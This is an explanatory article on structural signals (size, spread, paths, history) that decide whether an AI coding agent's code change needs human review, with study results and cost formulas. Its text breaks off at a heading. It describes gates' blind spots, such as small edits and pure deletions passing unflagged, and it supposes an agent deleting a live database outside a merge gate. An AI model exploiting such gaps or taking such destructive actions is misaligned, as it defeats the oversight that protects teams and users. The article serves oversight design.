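# Structural signals that an AI agent's code change needs human review

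## What structural signals are and what they are asked to predict

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. It usually submits its work as a change, which is one proposed modification to a codebase. Different tools call this a commit, a diff or a pull request. Software teams have traditionally asked a second person to read each change before accepting it, but agents now produce changes faster than people can read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and attributes over 80% of that rise to agents. Teams therefore need a way to choose which changes a person will check.

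A structural signal is a feature of a change that a program can compute from metadata, file paths, line counts or simple text patterns, without interpreting what the code means. A gate is a rule or score, often built from such signals, that determines whether a change may proceed or must wait for human review. A flag is a gate result that requires the change to wait.

### A change and its path to users

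Git and other version control systems present a change as a list of files, with the lines added to and deleted from each. An altered line counts once as a deletion and once as an addition. In an invented case, someone asks an agent to stop a website from logging users out too early, and the agent proposes this:

| File | Lines added | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| src/login/session.py | 41 | 12 |
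| tests/test_session.py | 30 | 0 |
| tests/test_timeout.py (whole file removed) | 0 | 58 |
| requirements.txt | 1 | 0 |
| .github/workflows/deploy.yml | 2 | 1 |

Real agent changes are often smaller. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 changes that developers made using the agent Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made without it, across 157 open-source projects. The median change touched two files in both groups. The median was 48 lines added and 7 deleted with the agent, and 24 added and 8 deleted without it. The groups differed more in how often a change served several purposes. This was true of 39.9% of the merged agent changes that the researchers classified by hand, and 12.2% of the human ones. The most common pairings joined a feature, a fix or a refactoring with its tests, which is a harmless reason for a change to look scattered.

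A proposed change reaches users through CI/CD, the automated pipeline that builds, tests and deploys code. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, a change goes through peer review and automated tests, then merges into the shared codebase. Engineers release it to a small group first (a "canary" release), widen the release in stages, watch the logs and roll back if something breaks. Some bad changes still get through. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. The changes go through tests, review and canary releases, but a small fraction cause severe incidents through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or misconfiguration.

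A gate can sit at several points on this path. The earliest is before a command runs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a personal policy that lets the agent restart services freely but requires fresh confirmation for every recursive deletion, branch deletion or forced overwrite of shared history. A gate before merging can use the whole change, so most structural signals belong there. A gate before deployment holds back code that the team has already accepted. Its crudest form is the deployment freeze, which blocks every change regardless of its risk, as Kurup (2026) points out in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, a study at Amazon's Prime Video.

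Where a checkpoint sits matters most when the harm is permanent. Jarmak notes that when deploying a change makes its effects permanent, any later check comes too late to do more than record what happened. Similarly, a gate before merging cannot stop an agent from deleting a live database from the command line, because that command never appears in the list of changed files.

### The families of signal and their cost

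The invented change above triggers every family of signal, and each can be detected without knowing whether the new login code works. The change's size, or churn (lines added plus lines deleted), is 145, spread over five files in four directories. One of those files is in the login code, which most teams would consider sensitive. The change deletes an entire test file. It edits deploy.yml, a pipeline file that controls how code reaches the live system, and adds a dependency (a package that someone else maintains) to requirements.txt. If one of the new lines in deploy.yml reads "contents: write", which gives the pipeline permission to alter the repository, a plain text search will find it.

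Teams often add facts from the project's history. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model used at Meta with around a dozen features, which engineers selected from almost 100 candidates. Its features include the number of files, the number of changed lines relative to the size of the file, whether the file or its folder had been involved in an earlier incident, whether the code belongs to a highly critical service, and how many changes the author had landed before.

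These features take little computation. Running the code needs a working build and enough time, and Jarmak observes that in large codebases, tests can be too slow or too partial to run in full on every change. Having a language model read the change needs specialised processors. Abreu and colleagues compared a logistic regression built on such features with two fine-tuned language models. The logistic regression trains in minutes on ordinary processors, and it scores a change by multiplying the change's features by fitted weights and adding up the results. Fine-tuning the language models for the same job took about two to four hours on a cluster of 64 Nvidia A100 chips. However, the logistic regression requires engineers to spend time defining the features and keeping them accurate.

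Relying only on structural signals also reduces accuracy. A change that only adds comments cannot cause an incident, but Abreu and colleagues warn that their simple model may flag it because it touches a file with a bad history. The same model can pass a code pattern that repeatedly causes incidents. When they held back the riskiest 10% of changes, the simple model caught 27.9% of the changes that caused incidents, and the better of the fine-tuned language models caught 42.3%. Meta (2025) later said that its risk score uses a fine-tuned language model to evaluate both the code and its metadata, so the current score is no longer purely structural. Adams and colleagues give a similar reason for combining structural checks with a model that reads the code. They say such a model can clear a large but trivial refactoring and can catch a logic error that no path or line count would reveal.

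### Four things a signal may predict

"Risky" can mean at least four things, and a signal that predicts one of them well may predict another badly.

Most academic work has tried to predict defects. Earlier models identified defect-prone files, but developers still had to search each file for the part worth checking. To reduce that effort, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, predicted defects for single changes instead. Researchers usually label a change as defective by tracing a later bug fix back to it, a method that Abreu and colleagues call rather noisy. Misirli, Shihab and Kamei (2015), in *Studying high impact fix-inducing changes*, also object that the label treats all defective changes as having the same impact, so a misspelt button counts as much as a corrupted payment record.

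A production incident is a failure in the live system that affects users or the business. Meta's criteria include the loss of a core function with no workaround, many critical customer reports of the same problem, and serious faults in privacy, security, pricing or billing. Area experts trace each incident to its cause, which makes the labels much more reliable than those in defect research, though there are far fewer of them. An incident does not require a bug, since a correct feature can still overload a server. *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) defines risk as the likelihood that a change has a negative impact on products and processes, whether or not it introduces a bug.

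An irreversible loss is harm that a team cannot undo by restoring the earlier code. For example, if a change deletes a table of customer records, restoring the code does not recover them. This target is the hardest to learn from data. Jarmak points out that rare, severe failures may require more observations than a team can plausibly accumulate, so a record without such failures is only weak evidence of safety.

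Review effort is a different target because it concerns the reviewer's time rather than the damage a change might do. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) count the reviews and comments on each agent change and call the top fifth "high cost". Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, note that a correct change may be hard to review if it lacks a rationale or test evidence, while an incomplete one may be easy to review if it explains its intent and limits its scope.

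The size of a change seems to predict the effort of reviewing it better than it predicts risk. Dao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of an agent's change and review effort. Kurup predicted risky changes at Prime Video and in a public dataset of Apache projects, and found that the numbers of lines added and deleted were noisy predictors, while the structural complexity of the code was a substantially stronger one. The two studies used different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the difference makes sense because a long change takes a long time to read whether or not it is dangerous. The relationship between size and effort also depends on how effort is measured. Dao and colleagues cite earlier work in which size correlated only weakly with the time a change took to merge.

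Meta's figures show a similar gap between two measures of harm. Adams and colleagues report on RADAR, a system that lets low-risk changes merge without the usual human review. The changes RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but engineers reverted them (took them back out) at one third of the rate of other changes. RADAR selects changes partly by a score that Meta trained to predict incidents, so their much lower incident rate is unsurprising.

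### Measuring a gate

Whichever target a team chooses, the same measures describe how well a gate does. The base rate is the share of all changes that turn out bad. Recall is the share of bad changes that the gate flags, and precision is the share of flagged changes that are bad. Writing TP for bad changes flagged, FP for good changes flagged and FN for bad changes missed:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

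precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The review budget is the share of changes, or of changed lines, that people have time to inspect. A team with a budget of 20% can rank its changes by score and read the top fifth. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random bad change above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike AUC, precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a model with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly wrong flags when bad changes are rare.

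In an invented example, a team receives 10,000 changes, of which 10 are bad. Its gate has a recall of 80% and also flags 5% of the good changes.

| | Bad | Good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 500 | 508 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,490 | 9,492 |
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 508 flags are correct, a precision of 1.6%. Reviewers must open about 63 flagged changes for each bad one among them. If 1,000 of the 10,000 changes were bad, the same gate would flag 800 bad changes and 450 good ones, and its precision would be 64%. Precision measured on a dataset with an unnaturally high share of bad changes is therefore a poor guide to the workload a team would face.

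Abreu and colleagues tested their models on the natural mix: 181,052 changes, of which 305 (0.17%) caused severe incidents. Flagging changes at random would take 594 flags to hit one of these. The figures for the simple model work out as follows:

| Share of changes held back | Share of incident-causing changes caught | Flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 159 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 213 |
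| 50% | 84.6% | 351 |

Meta used the 5% level at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix a failure, and the 50% level during periods of heavy use such as Black Friday. Even the strictest selection was wrong 158 times out of 159.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether such a gate is worth having depends on what a bad change costs. Let *p* be the chance that a change is bad, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the problem, and *R* the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the team pays *R* and still suffers the loss whenever the change is bad and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Review is the cheaper course when

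*R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *L* × *c* > *R*.

Herbold (2019), in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, works out what this implies for a whole gate. Across the flagged changes, the average *p* is simply the precision. In the simplest case, where every review costs the same and every bad change does the same damage, a gate beats having no review at all if

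*L* / *R* > 1 / (precision × *c*).

There is also an upper limit on how harmful a bad change can be before reviewing everything becomes better than accepting the bad changes that the gate misses. Measured in reviews, that limit is the number of unflagged changes divided by the number of bad ones among them, and divided again by *c*. With perfect reviewers, the invented gate above is worth using if the harm from a bad change equals the effort of between about 63 and 4,746 reviews. If reviewers catch only half of the problems, both limits double.

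These ranges allow very low precision. Herbold simulated predictions for the files of fifteen Apache projects and found that, for most of them, a precision below 25% could save money as long as recall was high. The simulation did not test whether real models reach that recall, and Herbold leaves out the cost of setting up and running the predictions.

For Meta's 10% level, the same formulas give limits of about 213 and 741 reviews. A severe outage at a company of Meta's size very probably costs more than 741 code reviews. On this arithmetic alone, Meta should give every change an extra review, but it does not have enough people to do so, which makes the review budget a separate constraint.

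The weakest term in the rule is *c*, because it varies with what reviewers are asked to check. People who must look at everything look less closely at each case, and a team that sees hundreds of false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. For some failures, *c* may be close to zero. Adams and colleagues report that domain experts at Meta examined the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them, so sending those changes to a person would have added work without preventing any incidents.

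The rule also explains why a flag that is nearly always wrong can be worth raising. Suppose a review costs $60 and catches half of all problems (all figures here are invented). If an ordinary change has a 2% chance of containing a bug that would cost $2,000, the expected saving from review is 0.02 × $2,000 × 0.5 = $20, which is less than the review costs. A change that deletes a database table might have only a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, but that mistake would permanently destroy the data, at a loss of $2 million. The expected saving is then 0.001 × $2,000,000 × 0.5 = $1,000, more than sixteen times the cost of the review, even though 999 out of 1,000 such flags would be false alarms. Canary releases and quick rollbacks keep *L* small for changes that a team can reverse, but they would not bring back the deleted table.

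In practice nobody knows that the chance is 0.1%, because the event is too rare to measure. A team can still use the rule to calculate the value of *p* below which review costs more than it saves, which in this example is $60 / ($2,000,000 × 0.5), or 6 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance is lower than that, the team would need about 50,000 such deletions without a mistake. Few teams will ever have that record, so it is reasonable to require a person's approval for every change of this kind, however often the approval turns out to have been unnecessary.

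## The size and spread of a change

Mistaken database deletions are too rare to learn from, but ordinary bugs are common, and a project's history shows when developers fixed them. Since 2000, researchers have used these histories to train models that estimate the chance that a new change contains a bug. The size of a change and its spread across files are among the oldest inputs to these models, and size is often the most informative.

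### How researchers label changes as defective

A model needs examples of good and bad changes, but developers rarely go back and mark a change as bad. Kamei and colleagues recovered the labels for most of their projects with SZZ, an algorithm that carries the initials of its inventors (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller). It works backwards from bug fixes:

1. Search the messages attached to changes for words such as "fixed" or "bug", and for bug numbers.
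2. Look up each number in the project's bug tracker to confirm that the change really fixed a bug.
3. List the old lines that the fix altered, and use version control to find the change that last touched each one. Label those earlier changes defective.

All other changes count as clean. The researchers then compute each change's features and fit a classifier to find which combinations of features distinguish defective changes from clean ones.

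These labels contain several kinds of error. If someone re-indented a faulty line before the fix, SZZ labels the re-indentation as the cause. If the fix only adds a missing check, it alters no old line, so the faulty change keeps its clean label. A change that only deletes lines leaves nothing for a later fix to alter, so SZZ can never label it defective. *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues) left such changes out of its data for this reason. A model trained on SZZ labels therefore cannot learn that pure deletions are dangerous. Recent changes also look safer than they are, because nobody has found their bugs yet. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) discarded the last six months of each project's history to avoid this.

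The matching rules also make a large difference. Kamei and colleagues counted a fix to the Mozilla browser project only if they could trace it to a bug report, and they classified 5% of Mozilla's changes as defective. An earlier study, which skipped this check and used a much smaller sample, put the share at 29.9%.

Another error is directly related to size. Morita and colleagues point out that a large change has more "surface area" to which later fixes can be traced. If a fix altered one old line at random, that line would be fifty times as likely to come from a 500-line change as from a 10-line change, however carefully the larger change was written. Part of the measured link between size and defects may therefore come from the labelling.

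### The features, and a measure of spread

Kamei and colleagues computed 14 features of each change, all from the project's history:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the touched files before the change |
| Spread | Number of files, directories and subsystems (top-level directories) touched; entropy |
| Purpose | Whether the message describes a bug fix |
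| File history | How many developers had changed the files before; average time since the files last changed; number of separate changes that last touched them |
| Author experience | Author's earlier changes in total; the same total with recent years weighted more heavily; author's earlier changes to the same subsystem |

Entropy measures how evenly a change spreads its edits over the files it touches. If *p*ₖ is the share of the modified lines that fall in file *k*, then

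*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

If a change modifies 25 lines in each of four files, each file's share is 1/4. Since log₂(1/4) is −2, *H* = 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If 97 of the 100 lines are instead in one file and each of the others has one, *H* = 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. Both changes touch four files and 100 lines, so counting files and lines does not distinguish them. The second might be a new function in one file with a one-line adjustment in each file that calls it.

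Kamei and colleagues then divide by log₂ *n*, the highest entropy possible for *n* files, which gives 1 for the even split and 0.12 for the lopsided one. The login change in the previous section, with 145 lines over five files, has an entropy of 1.70 bits, or 0.73 after this division. Even edits to two files and to forty files both score 1 after the division, so a gate that uses the divided figure also needs the number of files.

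Later results suggest that entropy adds only a little to the simple counts. When Morita and colleagues ranked 20 features by their importance to a model, entropy came last in one project and eighth in the other. Bludau and Pretschner found it among the most important features in one of six projects.

### What the features predicted in eleven projects

Kamei and colleagues tested the features on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used a logistic regression and flagged every change it gave a probability above 0.5. To stop the model from just learning that most changes are clean, they discarded clean changes from the training data until the two classes were equal in size, but they did not rebalance the test data.

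On average, the model classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of the defective ones, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defective. The 68% figure is of little use to a team, since a model that called every Mozilla change clean would be right 95% of the time. The open-source projects received an average of 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were defective. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 of them correctly.

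That workload looks light because defects were common, affecting up to 36% of changes in the open-source projects. One commercial project, a telephone switching system, had about 2.5 defective changes for every 100 clean ones, and the model's precision there was very low. Incidents like those at Meta are rarer still, at 0.17% of changes. The study's open-source records are also old, running from 1996 to 2010, and people wrote the code.

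Changing more files raised the predicted risk in both open-source and commercial projects, as did adding more lines relative to the length of the files. The effects of experience and history were less consistent. More author experience lowered the predicted risk in three projects but raised it in three others, perhaps because experienced developers take on the hardest code. A long gap since the files last changed lowered the predicted risk in the open-source projects but raised it in two commercial ones. A team can therefore use the file count as a risk signal with some confidence, but it would have to fit the history and experience features to its own records. Experience has no clear meaning for an agent, since the same model may have written thousands of earlier changes without retaining anything from them.

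### Why small changes can repay more reading

In 1971 Fumio Akiyama proposed what may be the first law of software size: the number of defects in a program is 4.86 + 0.018 × its lines of code. Taken literally, the formula gives about 23 defects for a 1,000-line program and 6.7 for a 100-line one, so the shorter program has almost three times as many defects per line.

The same can be true of changes. In this invented example, a team receives 100 changes of two sizes:

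| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 90 | 10 |
| Modified lines in each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each is defective | 10% | 50% |
| Expected number of defective changes | 9 | 5 |
| Lines to read for each defective change | 100 | 2,000 |

Suppose a project has 90 small changes of 10 lines each, of which 9 are defective, and 10 large changes of 1,000 lines each, of which 5 are defective. A large change is five times as likely to be defective as a small one, but takes a hundred times as long to read. Suppose also that reviewers have time for 20% of the 10,900 modified lines and notice every defect they read. If they start with the large changes, because those are more likely to be defective, they finish two and can expect to find one of the 14 defective changes, or 7%. If they start with the smallest, they finish all the small changes and one large one,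 and can expect to find 9.5 of the 14, or 68%.

Kamei and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they measured how many defective changes reviewers would find by inspecting 20% of all modified lines. If reviewers took changes in order of their predicted probability of being defective, they would find only 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% in a random order. Kamei and colleagues then trained a linear regression, called EALR (effort-aware linear regression), to predict defects per modified line. With its ranking, reviewers would find 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% across all eleven projects. They would find half of the defective changes in the project where EALR did best, but fewer than in a random order on Mozilla.

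### The argument over reading small changes first

If dividing by size helps so much, a team might not need a trained model at all. *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (Yang et al., 2016) tested this idea on the six open-source projects. It ranked the changes by each of twelve features separately, lowest value first, leaving out lines added and deleted. These rankings needed no labels or training. The best one used the length of the touched files before the change. It put changes to short files first, and these are usually short changes too. With the same 20% budget, it found 12 to 27 percentage points more of the defective changes than EALR, depending on how the data was split.

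Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, reran Yang and colleagues' experiment from the published code and disagreed with their conclusion. Yang and colleagues had pooled their results across projects. When Fu and Menzies looked at each project separately, most of the twelve rankings did worse than the trained models, and no single ranking was best on every project. A team would need labelled history to learn which one suited its project. Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, a method that tries every ranking on past changes and keeps the best. It beat the standard trained models on recall but not on precision. They concluded that labels help, though not "outstandingly", and endorsed the search for simpler methods.

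A third group asked why the simple ranking had found so much. Huang, Xia and Lo (2018), in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, showed that a few enormous changes account for most of the modified lines in every project. In Columba, an email program, a single change made up 13% of them, so reading it would use about two thirds of the budget. A ranking that avoids such changes has room for a great many small ones. These are the averages that Huang and colleagues report when they trained on two months of changes and tested on two later months, with a budget of 20% of lines:

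| Order of reading | Defective changes found | Share of all changes opened | Precision | False alarms before the first defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predicted defects per line (EALR) | 31% | 33% | 20% | 1 |
| Shortest files first | 43% | 60% | 16% | 53 |
| Best single feature on past data (OneWay) | 42% | 52% | 19% | 65 |
| Classify, then sort by risk per line (CBS+) | 47% | 33% | 28% | 1 |

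Reviewers who start with the shortest files have to open 60% of all changes, and a line count doesn't include the time they spend switching between changes. They would also see an average of 53 false alarms before the first real defect, and few people would keep trusting a tool after that. CBS+, designed by Huang and colleagues, avoids both problems by first separating the changes that look defective from those that look clean, then sorting each group by the predicted probability of a defect divided by size.

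Simple rankings remain hard to beat on recall, however. Bludau and Pretschner compared several methods on six more recent projects, using changes from 2015 to 2020. Reading the smallest changes first found 54% of the defective ones within 20% of the lines. CBS+ found 49% with the usual features, and 62% when they added data on each change's progress through review and on the code's structure. But the simple ranking's flags were much less accurate, and the best model scored more than twice as high on a measure that combines recall with precision.

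All these tests also ignore the order in which development happens, and Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that they therefore overstate how well the methods would work. A ranking needs the whole list of changes at once, but a gate has to decide on each change as it arrives, without seeing later ones.

The dispute is about how to allocate a fixed amount of reading, and its answer can mislead a team that is designing a gate. A team that reads small changes first lets the largest ones through unread, although those are individually the most likely to be defective. Whether that is sensible depends on how much damage a bug does. By the rule in the previous section, a review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *c* is greater than *R*, and size raises both *p* and *R*. If reviewers in the invented example are perfect and a bug's harm is equivalent to the effort of reading 500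 lines, a small change is worth reviewing (0.1 × 500 = 50, which is more than the 10 lines to read) and a large one is not (0.5 × 500 = 250, which is less than 1,000). Both are worth reviewing once the harm exceeds 2,000 lines of reading. Bugs that reach users will often do more harm than that, so a gate has good reason to flag large changes even though reviewing them is an inefficient way to find minor bugs.

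### Volume and code structure at Prime Video

Kurup's study of commits at Amazon's Prime Video is the most direct challenge to size as a signal. Kurup linked incident reports to the commits that caused them, which gave 149 risky commits to compare with 2,831 safe ones. Engineers write these reports after an outage, and domain experts checked the links from 2024, so the labels are probably more reliable than those from SZZ.

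The study divides 28 features into three groups. The first, volume, covers the lines and blocks added, deleted and modified, and the number of files. The second, code structure, covers file length, the numbers of classes and methods, nesting depth and the number of separate paths through the code. The third group covers the type of change and violations of coding style. Kurup trained a model on different combinations of these features and compared their F1 scores. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

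| Features in the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except volume | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except code structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| Code structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Change type and style only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |
| Volume only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |

On these figures, a team that measures the structure of the code gains nothing by also counting changed lines. However, the way Kurup tested the model may have favoured the structure measures. Kurup used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the commits into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth and repeats this for each part. The risky commits came from about 100 code reviews in only 40 software packages, and Kurup mentions no step to keep related commits in the same part. Two commits from one package, or even one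 review, could therefore have been split between the training and test data.

This would help some features more than others. A file's length, number of methods and deepest nesting change little from one commit to the next, so together they nearly identify the file. A model could use them to learn which files had caused incidents and recognise those files in the test, without learning anything about risk in new code. The number of changed lines varies from commit to commit, so it can't be used to identify the file in this way.

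Other figures give some support to this suspicion. A logistic regression on the same features reached an F1 of only 0.145, and such simple models are much worse at memorising particular files. Of Bludau and Pretschner's projects, Jenkins had the most similar share of bad changes, at 4.3%, and their best model reached an F1 of 0.24 there. The data differ, so this does not prove a leak between training and testing. A test on later commits from packages absent from the training data would be far more convincing. Kurup leaves testing on later data to future work, but elsewhere describes the headline figures as results on "held-out 2024 production data".

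The structure measures also partly measure size, since they include file length. They take more work to obtain than counts of changed lines and files, which version control provides immediately for any programming language. Kurup's team first wrote separate scripts for each language to measure structure, but found them too fragile to maintain. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, read the code and return the numbers. On 60 samples, the model's numbers had an average correlation of 0.73 with those from the scripts. Bludau and Pretschner used conventional parsers, which need a grammar for each language. Their most consistently useful new feature still measures how much a change adds, but more finely than a line count. It is the number of elements added to the code's syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from the text.

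### Small changes that cause defects

Any gate that relies on size will pass small changes, and some of them are harmful. Kamei and colleagues found that the defective changes their models missed tended to touch few files. Morita and colleagues give an example in which a single line changes from "i--" (subtract one from i) to "i++" (add one). The change touches one file and has an entropy of zero, but it makes the condition on the next line false, so the program runs entirely different code.

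To detect such effects, Morita and colleagues ran each project's tests before and after every change and recorded which lines of code started or stopped running. They added seven features based on these records to a model that already had the usual ones. In Apache Commons Lang, a library of programming utilities, precision rose from 0.286 to 0.414 and AUC from 0.674 to 0.714. In Commons Math, precision rose from 0.213 to 0.272 and AUC from 0.762 to 0.772. Precision rose more for changes that only modified existing functions, from 0.129 to 0.414 in Lang and from 0.191 to 0.381 in Math.

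The evidence is thin, because Lang had only 54 defective changes and Math 200. In Math, defective changes unexpectedly disturbed less of the untouched code than clean changes did, and Morita and colleagues could not explain why. The method is also slow. The tests took nearly five minutes per change for Lang and 74 minutes for Math, although a project that already runs its tests on every change would need extra time only for the recording.

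A team that wants a lightweight gate therefore needs a signal other than size to catch small, dangerous changes. In the login example, the edit to the deployment file is only three lines long, so a gate would have to flag it by its path.

### How agent changes differ from human ones

The thresholds and weights in this research come almost entirely from changes written by people, so they apply to agents only if agents' changes look similar. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 changes by five coding agents with 5,081 changes by people, all accepted by open-source projects on GitHub. A randomly chosen human change touches more files than a randomly chosen agent change about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is also about 72% for deleted lines, and about 64% for added lines. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot's changes were consistently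 small and local, while those by Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more.

The largest difference was in commits, the separately saved steps that make up a pull request, but its direction is unclear. Ogenrwot and Businge write that people's changes often involve more commits, yet their totals average about 18 commits per agent change and fewer than 5 per human change. A few agent changes with very high commit counts could explain both results, but they do not discuss the discrepancy. Commit practices also vary, and one tool may save after every edit while another saves only at the end. Until someone resolves the question, a gate should not treat a high or low commit count as a warning.

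Watanabe and colleagues found a different pattern for Claude Code. The median number of files changed was the same as in human changes, but the median number of added lines was twice as high. They compared changes by the same developers, so their study is better evidence of what happens when someone starts using Claude Code than the broader comparison, which mixes agents, projects and tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that agent changes have no typical size or spread that a team could build into a rule.

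This affects where a team should set its thresholds. Suppose it flags any change that touches more files than 90% of its past human changes did. If its agents make smaller changes, the rule will flag fewer than 10% of them, whether or not they are safer. The team can correct the flagging rate by calculating the threshold from each agent's own changes, but it still won't know whether the largest changes are the ones that fail. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest looking more closely at agent changes that delete a lot or touch many files, but they add that further work must establish whether such changes are riskier.

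## Forecasting review effort for agent pull requests

Much of the research on agents' code changes uses one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories. For 33,596 of these pull requests, from repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity), it also includes reviews, comments, diffs and event histories. Data collection ended on 1 August 2025.

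Li and colleagues list questions that others could answer with the data. One is how well early signals about a change, such as the file paths it touches, predict that it will be rejected or take effort to review. A separate question is which changes reach production and stay there without a revert or an urgent patch. Most forecasting studies have taken up the first question.

Codex wrote 65% of the changes in the smaller set, and Claude Code wrote only 459. In late October 2026, Claude Code had about five times Codex's volume in Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a running count of public pull requests that carry an agent's mark. The AIDev results therefore describe the agents of mid-2025 and the habits of the people who used them.

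### What a program can know at the start

A gate that acts when an agent opens a change can use only the information available at that moment. Dao and colleagues studied review effort using 33,707 changes from AIDev and computed 35 features in two stages. The second stage adds the results of automated checks and comments from bots, which appear only after the change is opened. Their main forecasts use only the first-stage features, which include the number of lines added and deleted, the number of files touched, entropy, the programming language, the file types and the agent's name. The only features taken from the description are its length and whether it contains wording such as "plan:" or "steps:".

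The line counts may include work added after the pull request was opened. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) had to fetch commit times from GitHub for *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* because AIDev doesn't record them. Among the pull requests that contained tests, 99% of Copilot's changed no files when opened, because Copilot opens an empty request and fills it in afterwards. When the initial submission included tests, later commits revised them in 59% of Devin's pull requests but only 4% of Codex's.

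If a reviewer leaves ten comments on a short change and the agent responds with 200 new lines, the final totals show a large change with many comments, even though the change grew because of the comments. Dao and colleagues describe no step that removes later commits, so part of the link they found between size and effort may come from review making changes larger.

### Predicting the costliest fifth

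Dao and colleagues set the bar for a "high cost" change at the top fifth of their training data, counting reviews and comments. Leaving out those from bots changed only 1% of the labels. They then trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, and compared it with a model that knew only the number of changed lines. These are the AUCs:

| Test | Size alone | All opening features |
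|---|---|---|
| Later changes | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Changes in unseen repositories | 0.65 | 0.83 |

With a review budget of 20% of changes, the full model caught 69% of the costly ones.

Most agent changes receive little discussion, which helps in interpreting these scores. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that only 39.7% of changes in the smaller AIDev set drew a review or comment from any account other than their author's. The fifth of changes that took the most review effort therefore makes up about half of those that got any response. Much of the model's task is to separate changes that will get a response from those that won't, which is easier than telling a long discussion from a short one.

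Many of the silent changes are also easy to recognise. Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of changes merged within a minute of opening, and their figures for each agent imply that Codex wrote about 98% of these. A model given the agent's name can therefore predict that Codex's changes will usually take little effort to review. Some of these changes may have had an earlier review that AIDev doesn't record. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* explains that users can inspect the result and ask for revisions before they open a pull request.

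### What the two tests measure

The first test trains the model on the earliest 80% of changes and evaluates it on the latest 20%. Many repositories appear in both sets, so the result is most relevant to a team that already has a record of agent changes. The second test keeps whole repositories out of training, which is closer to the situation of a team that installs a ready-made model.

The other features add little in the first test because size alone already reaches an AUC of 0.933. The full model raises that by 0.024, out of a possible 0.067. On unseen repositories, where size alone reaches only 0.65, the full model raises the AUC by 0.18, out of a possible 0.35.

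It is less clear why size does so much worse on unseen repositories. A model with size as its only input should rank larger changes first whatever data it was trained on, so the two test sets must contain different mixtures of changes. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, also suggests this. It rises with the share of high-effort changes in the test set, and it was 0.87 on unseen repositories and 0.88 on later changes, although the AUCs were far apart. That is hard to explain unless high-effort changes were much more common in the unseen repositories, perhaps more than half of the total.

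The timing of the data may have contributed. Based on Haque and colleagues' monthly counts, the latest fifth of the changes dates from roughly the second half of July 2025. Russo notes that AIDev's last recorded closure comes less than four hours after the last change was opened. Changes in the first test therefore had anywhere from hours to two weeks to receive comments, so slow discussions would be missing from the labels.

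Russo estimated that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent changes take to be merged or closed, even after adjusting for the change, the agent and the repository's visible attributes. Testing on a different selection of unseen repositories could therefore also give a noticeably different score. These tests don't justify calling the "complexity fingerprint" of costly changes universal, as Dao and colleagues do. A team that adopts such a model should expect a score closer to 0.83 than to 0.957 until it has tested the model on its own changes.

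On the unseen repositories, a model given only the words in the file paths reached 0.75, which is better than size alone. Models given the description did little better than guessing, with 0.57 for one that counted words and 0.52 for CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. However, the length of the description was among the three features that most influenced the full model.

### A good ranking with poor precision

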